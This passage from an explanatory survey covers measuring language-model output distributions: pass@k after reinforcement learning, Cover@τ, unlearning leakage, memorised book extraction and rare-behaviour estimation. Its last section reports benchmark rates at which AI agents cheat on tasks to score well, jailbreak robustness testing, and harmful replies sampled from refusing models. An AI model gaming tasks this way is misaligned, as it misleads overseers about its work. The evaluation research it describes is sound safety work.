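| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.820 | 0.965 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.892 | 0.910 |

A model gets the best cross-entropy by matching the 90/10 split in the data. It would get the best pass@1 by always using the common rule, and the best pass@10 by using it about 56% of the time.

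Cross-entropy can also make a model look worse than it is. The divergence for a whole text is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. In a second experiment with paths of three different lengths, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile ended up about the same at all three lengths. A small fraction of the graphs were too hard for the model, and each extra step increased the divergence on those graphs without making them a larger fraction of the prompts.

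Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary training favours good coverage. If a model gives a training text less than 1/*N* of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that text is at least log *N* lower than the true distribution's, so a model that does this on many texts cannot be the best fit to the data. Under their assumptions, coverage therefore improves faster than cross-entropy as the training data grows.

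The coverage profile is rarely measurable, because nobody knows the reference probabilities of real text. It can be measured when a model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. In most other cases, researchers instead use pass@k on problems with checkable answers.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

On a single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k, but when scores are averaged over a set of problems, the model with the higher pass@1 can have the lower pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of samples and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, while the average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.5.

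In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported such reversals in many models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with their trained versions. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p truncation at 0.95, so the results describe distributions somewhat narrower than the models' full ones.

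The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 |
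|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The new problems numbered 821, so the drop from 69.1% to 63.9% means that the model solved about 43 fewer of them.

The paper's claim that base models "consistently" overtake the trained ones is too strong. In its comparison of six training algorithms, the models trained with all six scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, and three did so on the new Omni-MATH problems. These differences were at most 1.2 points. The evidence for a decline is stronger for the longer training run than for reinforcement learning in general.

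The lists of solved problems are more informative than the totals. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave high probability per token to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Two problems is a very small sample, and a model may almost never produce a long solution even when the solution's average probability per token is high.

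Lower entropy explains only part of the decline. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A model trained instead on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every *k* they tested. So training can widen coverage if the new solutions come from outside the model.

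### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

When a problem has a short answer, a model sampled many times can get it right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2025) object to treating pass@k at large *k* as the limit of what a model can reason out. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose test set contained only 30 different answers. With 8,192 samples, the model solved every problem at least once. Random guessing among 30 answers would solve 97% of such problems within 100 attempts.

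Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection by reading some of the solutions. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples, where accidents would matter most. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them, while the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that seemed easy to guess, they found valid solutions to five of six problems for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and to four of six for the trained one. Programs are hard to get right by guessing because they have to pass a set of tests, and the base models overtook the trained ones on programming problems too. Guessing probably inflates the mathematics results, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

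The alternative that Dragoi and colleagues propose, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. If problem *i* has a success rate of $p_i$ and there are *T* problems,

$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

One model might solve each problem in half of its samples, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first has a pass@10 of 0.999 but a Cover@0.8 of zero, while the second scores 0.5 on both.

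Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

All thresholds have equal weight when *k* is 1, but more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.02 when *k* is 256, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

The choice of threshold changed which training methods looked best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms and tested it on unfamiliar problems from two collections. In this table, the OMEGA figures are averages over five kinds of mathematics problem:

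| Method | Integration problems, Cover@0.2 | Integration problems, Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, Cover@0.2 | OMEGA, Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.7% | 39.7% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 57.7% | 48.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 60.0% | 55.7% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 62.0% | 56.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On the integration problems, GRPO ranked first at the low threshold, and KL-Cov, a method designed to keep outputs from narrowing too much, ranked first at the high one. On OMEGA, GRPO did better than GSPO at a threshold of 0.2 but worse at 0.8. The starting model solved 15% of the OMEGA problems at least a fifth of the time but solved hardly any of them reliably.

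However, Cover@τ does not identify guesses, because it uses only final answers, as pass@k does. A high threshold excludes rare correct answers whether they came from valid reasoning or luck. On one set of unfamiliar probability problems, the starting model led at thresholds below 0.01, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 0.025. Its successes were therefore rare, but someone would have to read the solutions to find out whether they were sound.

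### The evidence in late 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found changes in both directions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and made a second version of the Qwen model by adding 5,000 programming problems. These are the numbers of problems that the models solved at least once in 1,024 samples:

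| Model | Training problems | Test | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mathematics | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen | Mathematics | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 23 | 25 |
| Gemma | Mathematics | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen | Mathematics | CodeContests (377 problems) | 238 | 240 |
| Qwen | Mathematics and programming | CodeContests (377 problems) | 238 | 228 |

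The changes in Qwen's AIME totals are too small to support a conclusion. The base model had solved the two lost 2024 problems only three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 samples. If a model's true success rate is one in 1,024, it has a 37% chance of never succeeding in that many attempts, so another run could easily give a different count. Cheng and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.5 for each of the two Qwen results, which means that half the time, chance alone would produce a change at least as one-sided.

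Training did change the success rate on some individual problems. The trained Qwen model solved an area problem from AIME 2025 in 24 of its samples, while the base model never solved it. If the two models had the same success rate, the chance that all 24 successes would come from the trained model would be less than one in ten million.

CodeContests has clear examples of problems that a model stopped solving after training and problems that it began solving. The base model solved one problem in 375 of its 1,024 samples, at least one of which sorted the numbers first. After training on mathematics and programming, every program the model wrote for this problem was too slow. On another problem, the same training raised the number of successes from zero to 74. In total, the trained model failed on 22 problems that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not. A split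 at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so even here the net loss is uncertain.

The clearest gain was on BoxNet, a task from a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, although its pass@1 fell. Cheng and colleagues note that gains tend to be larger where the base model starts with low coverage. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training widened coverage, the opposite of what happened in the long Omni-MATH run.

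Reinforcement learning can narrow or widen the range of correct answers a model can reach through sampling, depending on the model, the training problems and the test. These comparisons use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies train.

### Why training can lose or gain solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to the small number of samples that training draws for each problem. A group in which every answer is wrong gives GRPO no learning signal. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its samples, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and at 0.2%, 98% contain none. Meanwhile, training on easier problems also changes the network, and may make the rare solution even rarer before training has rewarded it often enough.

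This could explain why pass@256 fell even on the problems that Yue and colleagues used for training. When they increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 rose slightly, as expected if this explanation is right. But they trained this model for only 220 steps, and stopping early may also have preserved its coverage. Zhou proposes training normally on problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeping the model close to its original distribution on the rest.

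For problems outside the training set, Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on strategies. In their mathematical model, a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the most training problems, and this preference carries over to similar prompts. Let *S* be the favoured strategies and *M* the ones that work on a new problem. In the limit of long training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

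$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's distribution over strategies.

Suppose a base model solves a type of programming problem with nested loops 70% of the time, binary search 28% of the time and sorting 2% of the time, and only sorting is fast enough for a new problem. Its pass@100 is 0.87. If training favours loops and binary search, sorting disappears and pass@100 falls to zero. If training favours binary search and sorting, loops disappear, the share of sorting rises to 2/30, or 6.7%, and pass@100 rises to 0.999. The model learns no new strategy in either case. Real training does not remove strategies this completely, but the example shows how the same process can widen or narrow coverage.

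Cheng and colleagues looked for such shifts by having a language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 problems by strategy. The average number of strategies in up to 16 samples per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 samples for the same problem. The base model may still be able to produce those strategies, since one that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

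Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what happens when a model knows the necessary steps but hardly ever combines them. Qu taught three small models two steps: moving the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu then asked them to carry out sequences of two to four steps. The models performed each step almost perfectly on its own but solved none of 150 test sequences in 64 attempts each.

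After reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still solved none. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average pass@1 of 47.6% over three training runs. Qu found in Gemma's records that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training sequences at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for training to build on, although the test had shown none.

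Reinforcement learning worked for the other models after they were taught with a small set of worked examples. After Qwen3-1.7B was taught with 100 worked sequences, reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 6.4% to 45.2% and its pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%. These results come from toy tasks, but they show that training can widen coverage considerably when correct answers start out rare. They also show why a score of zero is not evidence that an ability is absent. Even with no successes in 1,024 samples, the true success rate could be as high as 0.29% at the 95% confidence level.

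### What a checker makes possible

A high pass@k reveals an ability that may not show in the model's usual reply. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model produces any correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on, and to anyone who can test answers automatically, for example by running a program.

Without a checker, the same samples may not help much. On average, ten samples from the invented distribution contain four solutions ending in 12 and between four and five ending in 15, and we can't tell from the counts which solutions are right.

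The checker also has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose that one sample in a thousand is correct and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the answers it accepts will be correct.

Most users of a chatbot read one reply, so pass@1 describes their experience better than the success rate over many attempts. On CodeContests, training on mathematics and programming raised Qwen's pass@1 from 19.7% to 31.6%, while the number of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts fell from 238 to 228. Someone who asks for one program is better off with the trained model, although a system that can run a thousand programs per problem would do slightly better with the base model.

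## Forgotten and memorised text that a single output hides

Pass@k measures how easily sampling finds a correct answer, but correctness is only one property an output can have. We can choose any property we can recognise and add up the probabilities of all the outputs that have it, as we did for outputs with the same meaning.

The criterion of behavioural usefulness means choosing a property because a decision depends on it. A company about to release a model might want to know how often the model reveals a customer's phone number, and might not care how varied its other outputs are.

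Suppose the answer to the invented puzzle, 12, is a private number that the developer has promised to remove from the model. The most probable output is "I don't know", so the removal seems to have worked, but 40% of outputs reveal the number. In the same distribution, 0.1% of outputs falsely claim that the model used a calculator, which matters to someone worried about such claims. Behaviours much rarer than that require methods other than plain sampling.

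### Unlearning and the greedy test

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a trained model without harming its other abilities. The usual test is to ask the model about the removed material and check its greedy reply.

This test is easy to pass. Suppose the first token of the right answer had a probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers it to 0.3 while raising another token's to 0.4. Greedy decoding now always picks the other token, but plain sampling still produces the right first token 30% of the time.

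*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed testing the output distribution instead of a single output. Its method is to draw *n* samples for a question, score how much each one leaks, and calculate upper bounds on leakage that hold with a chosen confidence for any output distribution.

If each sample either leaks or does not, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the highest leak rate still reasonably compatible with the number of leaks observed. At 95% confidence, the bound is 3.0% for no leaks in 100 samples and 4.7% for one leak. A single clean sample only rules out leak rates above 95%. A greedy reply gives no bound because it is not a random sample.

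Leaks can also be partial, for example when a reply contains half of a private address. If *X* is a score between 0 and 1, the chance of leaking more than a fraction *t* satisfies

$$\Pr(X > t) \le 1 - F_n(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with confidence 1 − α, where $F_n(t)$ is the share of samples that scored *t* or less. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.038. This bound can therefore never fall below 3.8%, even if every sample is clean, while the yes-or-no bound would be 0.29%. Scholten and colleagues derive similar bounds for the average leakage and its standard deviation. For quick checks during development, they suggest adding twice the standard deviation of the scores to their mean.

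They applied the yes-or-no bound to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The observed rates were somewhat lower, since the bound allows for sampling error. In a separate test with questions about invented authors, pairs of unlearning methods had the same greedy score but very different scores across 1,024 samples.

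The same problem affects safety tests. When Scholten and colleagues gave three chat and base models 100 harmful requests, the sampled replies were more toxic on average than the greedy ones. Plain sampling has since become one of the standard recovery tests in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods.

### Leak@k

A leak rate describes a single draw, but users can ask the same question many times. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the worst of *k* samples. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the samples' leakage scores,

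$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

When every score is 0 or 1, this has the same form as pass@k, with a leak in place of a correct answer. The estimator also works with all possible groups of *k* among *n* samples, and averages the groups' highest scores. If we sort the scores from lowest to highest, the one in position *j* is the highest in $\binom{j-1}{k-1}$ of the groups, so the average is

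$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{j-1}{k-1}\,s_{(j)}$$

For example, three samples with scores of 0, 0.2 and 1 form three pairs, whose highest scores are 0.2, 1 and 1. The estimate of leak@2 is their average, 0.73.

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 samples per question on three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model must forget. MUSE-News asks about BBC news articles, and WMDP asks about hazardous biology. These are some of the TOFU results with plain sampling, where a sample scores 1 if it implies the correct answer:

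| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

NPO is a common unlearning method that treats the correct answers as rejected replies. Its score more than triples when 128 samples are drawn instead of one. On MUSE-News, where the score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, it rises from 0.23 to 0.94.

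Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute these leaks to the first revealing token. Greedy decoding never picks that token, but once sampling does, the model gives the tokens that follow high probability.

The last row of the table shows that a model can produce a correct answer without having memorised it. The authors are invented, so a model that never trained on them cannot remember them, but it still answers most questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Many of these answers are presumably guesses. One MUSE-News question asks which number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route. A model trained without the article produced the right number, 669, at least once in 64 samples, though its greedy reply was unrelated text.

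Leak@k therefore needs a baseline, which is the score of a model that never saw the material. With one sample, NPO's score is 0.037 above that baseline, about a third of the original model's excess of 0.119. With 128 samples, NPO retains nearly half of the excess. BLUR-NPO is below the baseline at every *k*, so the rise in its score is not evidence that it failed to forget. An average can still hide some remaining memory on particular questions.

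RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, is far below the baseline. It samples the model's answers, adds any leaking answers to the material to be forgotten, and trains the model again. The resulting model avoids correct answers much more than a model that had never seen the facts would. This suits a developer who wants a fact never to appear, but not one who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the fact.

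The entropy penalty in the table comes from Scholten and colleagues. It trains the model to vary less when asked about the removed material, so that samples stay close to the greedy reply. It greatly reduced the leakage risk in their tests, but here it did slightly worse than NPO alone. The two teams used different models and scores.

A low score can also mean the model is broken. On WMDP, a model trained with NPO scored 26% on four-option questions, however many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues drew. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When given no options, it wrote gibberish.

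Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. On TOFU, it hardly grew with *k* when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, probably because a threshold that low often leaves only the most probable token. With no truncation, leakage grew with *k* even at a temperature of 0.2. Developers should therefore test with the settings that users will have, including any that users can choose.

### The probability of a known passage

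Researchers usually test whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the beginning and checking whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with the probability *p* that a sample reproduces the rest.

The probability *p* that the model will complete a passage word for word can be calculated without sampling, because the text is already known. The researcher splits a 100-token passage in half and runs the model over all of it once. At each position in the second half, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the passage, and *p* is the product of these 50 probabilities. Most of the experiments below calculate *p* for top-k sampling, which keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so the researchers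 rescale those 40 probabilities to sum to 1. If any token in the second half falls outside the top 40 at its position, *p* is zero.

As with pass@k, the chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01, this gives:

| Samples | Chance of seeing the passage at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

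When *p* is 0.01, a researcher who draws 100 samples has a 37% chance of missing the passage, while one scoring pass gives *p* directly. Over 50 tokens, this *p* corresponds to an average probability of about 0.91 per token. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions.

In one example, the model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked the correct token second at the next position. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and produced different text from then on. With top-k sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

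Greedy decoding can underestimate or overestimate the risk that a model will reproduce its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them, while the share reproduced by repeated sampling levelled off at 9.04%. But someone who draws only a few samples will see less than the greedy figure suggests, because it took more than 17 samples before 1.3% of the emails had even a 50% chance of appearing.

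The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails in this test than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated the probability of the second half of each window given the first. They then worked out how much of the book lay in passages whose probability reached a given threshold:

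| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
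| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on a collection that contained both books, so a text's presence in the training data does not determine whether a model will reproduce it. Models of similar size also differed widely. At a threshold of 0.1%, the share of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek 67B.

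An average over many books hides these differences. For random passages from the whole collection, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text above the 0.1% threshold. The researchers chose half of these books deliberately, including many popular ones, so the 200 books do not represent the whole collection.

These figures also depend on the prompt. For *Beloved*, the share was about 12.5% when the model was given the preceding 50 tokens and nearly 80% when it was given 800. A high share also doesn't mean that a model will reproduce a book from beginning to end, since each measurement starts from the book's real text. *Harry Potter* was an exception, because a beam search with Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words. A search for high-probability text does reveal memorisation when it is this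 strong.

### Copies with small differences

None of these figures includes a copy with one comma missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, described earlier, also counts near copies, defined as those within five token edits of the original. Beam search does not find all of them, so the total probability of those it finds is a lower bound. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate by sampling could need 100,000 samples for a passage with a probability of 0.001.

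For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact text. The greedy continuation was slightly more probable, at 14.8%, and differed from the original in small ways. The exact text and near copies together had a probability of at least 71.6%.

The combined measure finds more memorised text overall. These are the shares of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data that OLMo 2 32B reproduced, counting a passage under the probability measure if it reached 0.1%:

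| Measure | Exact copies | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability | 1.42% | 2.57% |

With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the 0.1% threshold only when near copies were counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had zero probability under top-k sampling. Typical differences included the spacing around a dash.

### Whether a tiny probability counts

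A passage with a probability of one in a billion may still be far more likely than it would be if the model had never seen it. That difference is a reason to say the passage is "in" the model in a meaningful sense, even though plain sampling can produce any text.

Hayes and colleagues compared emails from Pythia 2.8B's training data with emails outside it. After 500,000 samples, 4.4% of the training emails would have at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues made a similar comparison with a novel published after Llama 3.1's training. None of its passages had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from standard copyright text and popular quotations.

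Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned such comparisons into a formal test. They score a passage and *N* similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

A passage that ranks above all 99 unseen passages gets a p-value of 0.01. If the unseen passages are a fair match for it, a passage the model never saw would rank this high at most 1% of the time.

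The test shows that short copies are weak evidence of memorisation. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, measured on newer articles, was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

For whole books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. They removed older quotations from the later books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* novel, and used the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage as the threshold for memorisation. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, the highest of which is equivalent to an average probability of 0.38 per token. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of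 *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold depends on a single later book, so these shares, unlike the Wikipedia results, have no guaranteed error rate.

The objection is wrong about what the model has learned, but right about what users will see. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand samples a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was in passages that would appear with 95% probability within 100,000 samples, or 18.7% if near copies count. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and is likely to appear within a realistic number of samples.

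The chance that a memorised passage will appear in practice depends on how many people use the model as well as on how often each person asks. Someone who tries once will probably not see a passage with a probability of 0.1%. But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that if a million people each gave the model the same opening, about 1,000 of them would get the passage. Few passages attract that many identical prompts. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit on acceptable risk, because a rate that is harmless for a stock phrase may be intolerable for a phone number.

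Someone with a model's weights may be able to recover information even when its output probability is very low. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes training a small decoder on the activations of unlearned models, layer by layer, and testing it on material held back from the decoder's training. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, much of the supposedly removed content was still recoverable from the activations. Sampling tests measure what people can get by prompting a model, which matters most for a model behind a commercial interface but is only part of the risk when the weights are public.

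## Rare behaviour and how its probability is estimated

Some unwanted behaviours are common enough that their probability can be estimated by counting. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat by finding a way to score well without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

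Even a 0.8% rate of cheating matters for an agent that works all day, because the agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks like these. For this reason, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

An average rate does not show in which scenarios the cheating happens. If every scenario counts equally, an average of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or that it cheats in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario.

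The rate also depends on which tasks the test includes. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. This figure and Gray Swan's 4.1% can both be correct, because the two tests use different tasks and may define cheating differently.

### What a clean record proves

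Counting takes many more samples when a behaviour is rare. If its true rate is *p*, the typical error of an estimate from *n* samples, as a fraction of *p*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a rate of 50%, 100 samples reduce this error to 10%. The false statement about a calculator in the invented distribution has a probability of 0.001, so reaching the same precision takes about 100,000 samples.

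With fewer samples, an evaluator may not see the statement at all. It appears at least once in 100 samples only 9.5% of the time, and in 1,000 samples 63% of the time. But a clean record still sets an upper limit on the rate, as in the unlearning tests. Setting the chance of *n* clean samples, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% confidence bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

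| Samples, all clean | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 clean samples to put the rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how well four models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the testers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons, and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these two models, the random attacks put an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of such attacks that would be universal jailbreaks. The expert-guided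 attacks do not tighten this bound, because they are not random draws from the same collection.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates of cheating from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that scores 0% may still cheat occasionally, and how high its true rate could be depends on the number of runs.

Bounds like these are loose compared with the scale of use. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). In a billion queries, a behaviour with an average probability of one in a million would occur about 1,000 times. To show by counting that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion queries, a developer would need about three billion samples in which it never appears.

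### Estimating the probability for one prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour. If *B*(*y*) is 1 when output *y* shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise,

$$p_{\text{elicit}}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,B(y)$$

The puzzle prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001 for the calculator statement. A prompt can have a small but nonzero elicitation probability even if the model refuses it nearly every time.

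Angell and colleagues looked for such prompts among 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into giving away their bank details. They gave the requests to five models trained to refuse them, without any jailbreak. They took one greedy reply and 10,000 samples per request, and had another model judge whether each reply was harmful:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
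|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If *q* is the altered model's distribution, the estimate from *k* of its outputs is

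$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,B(y_i)$$

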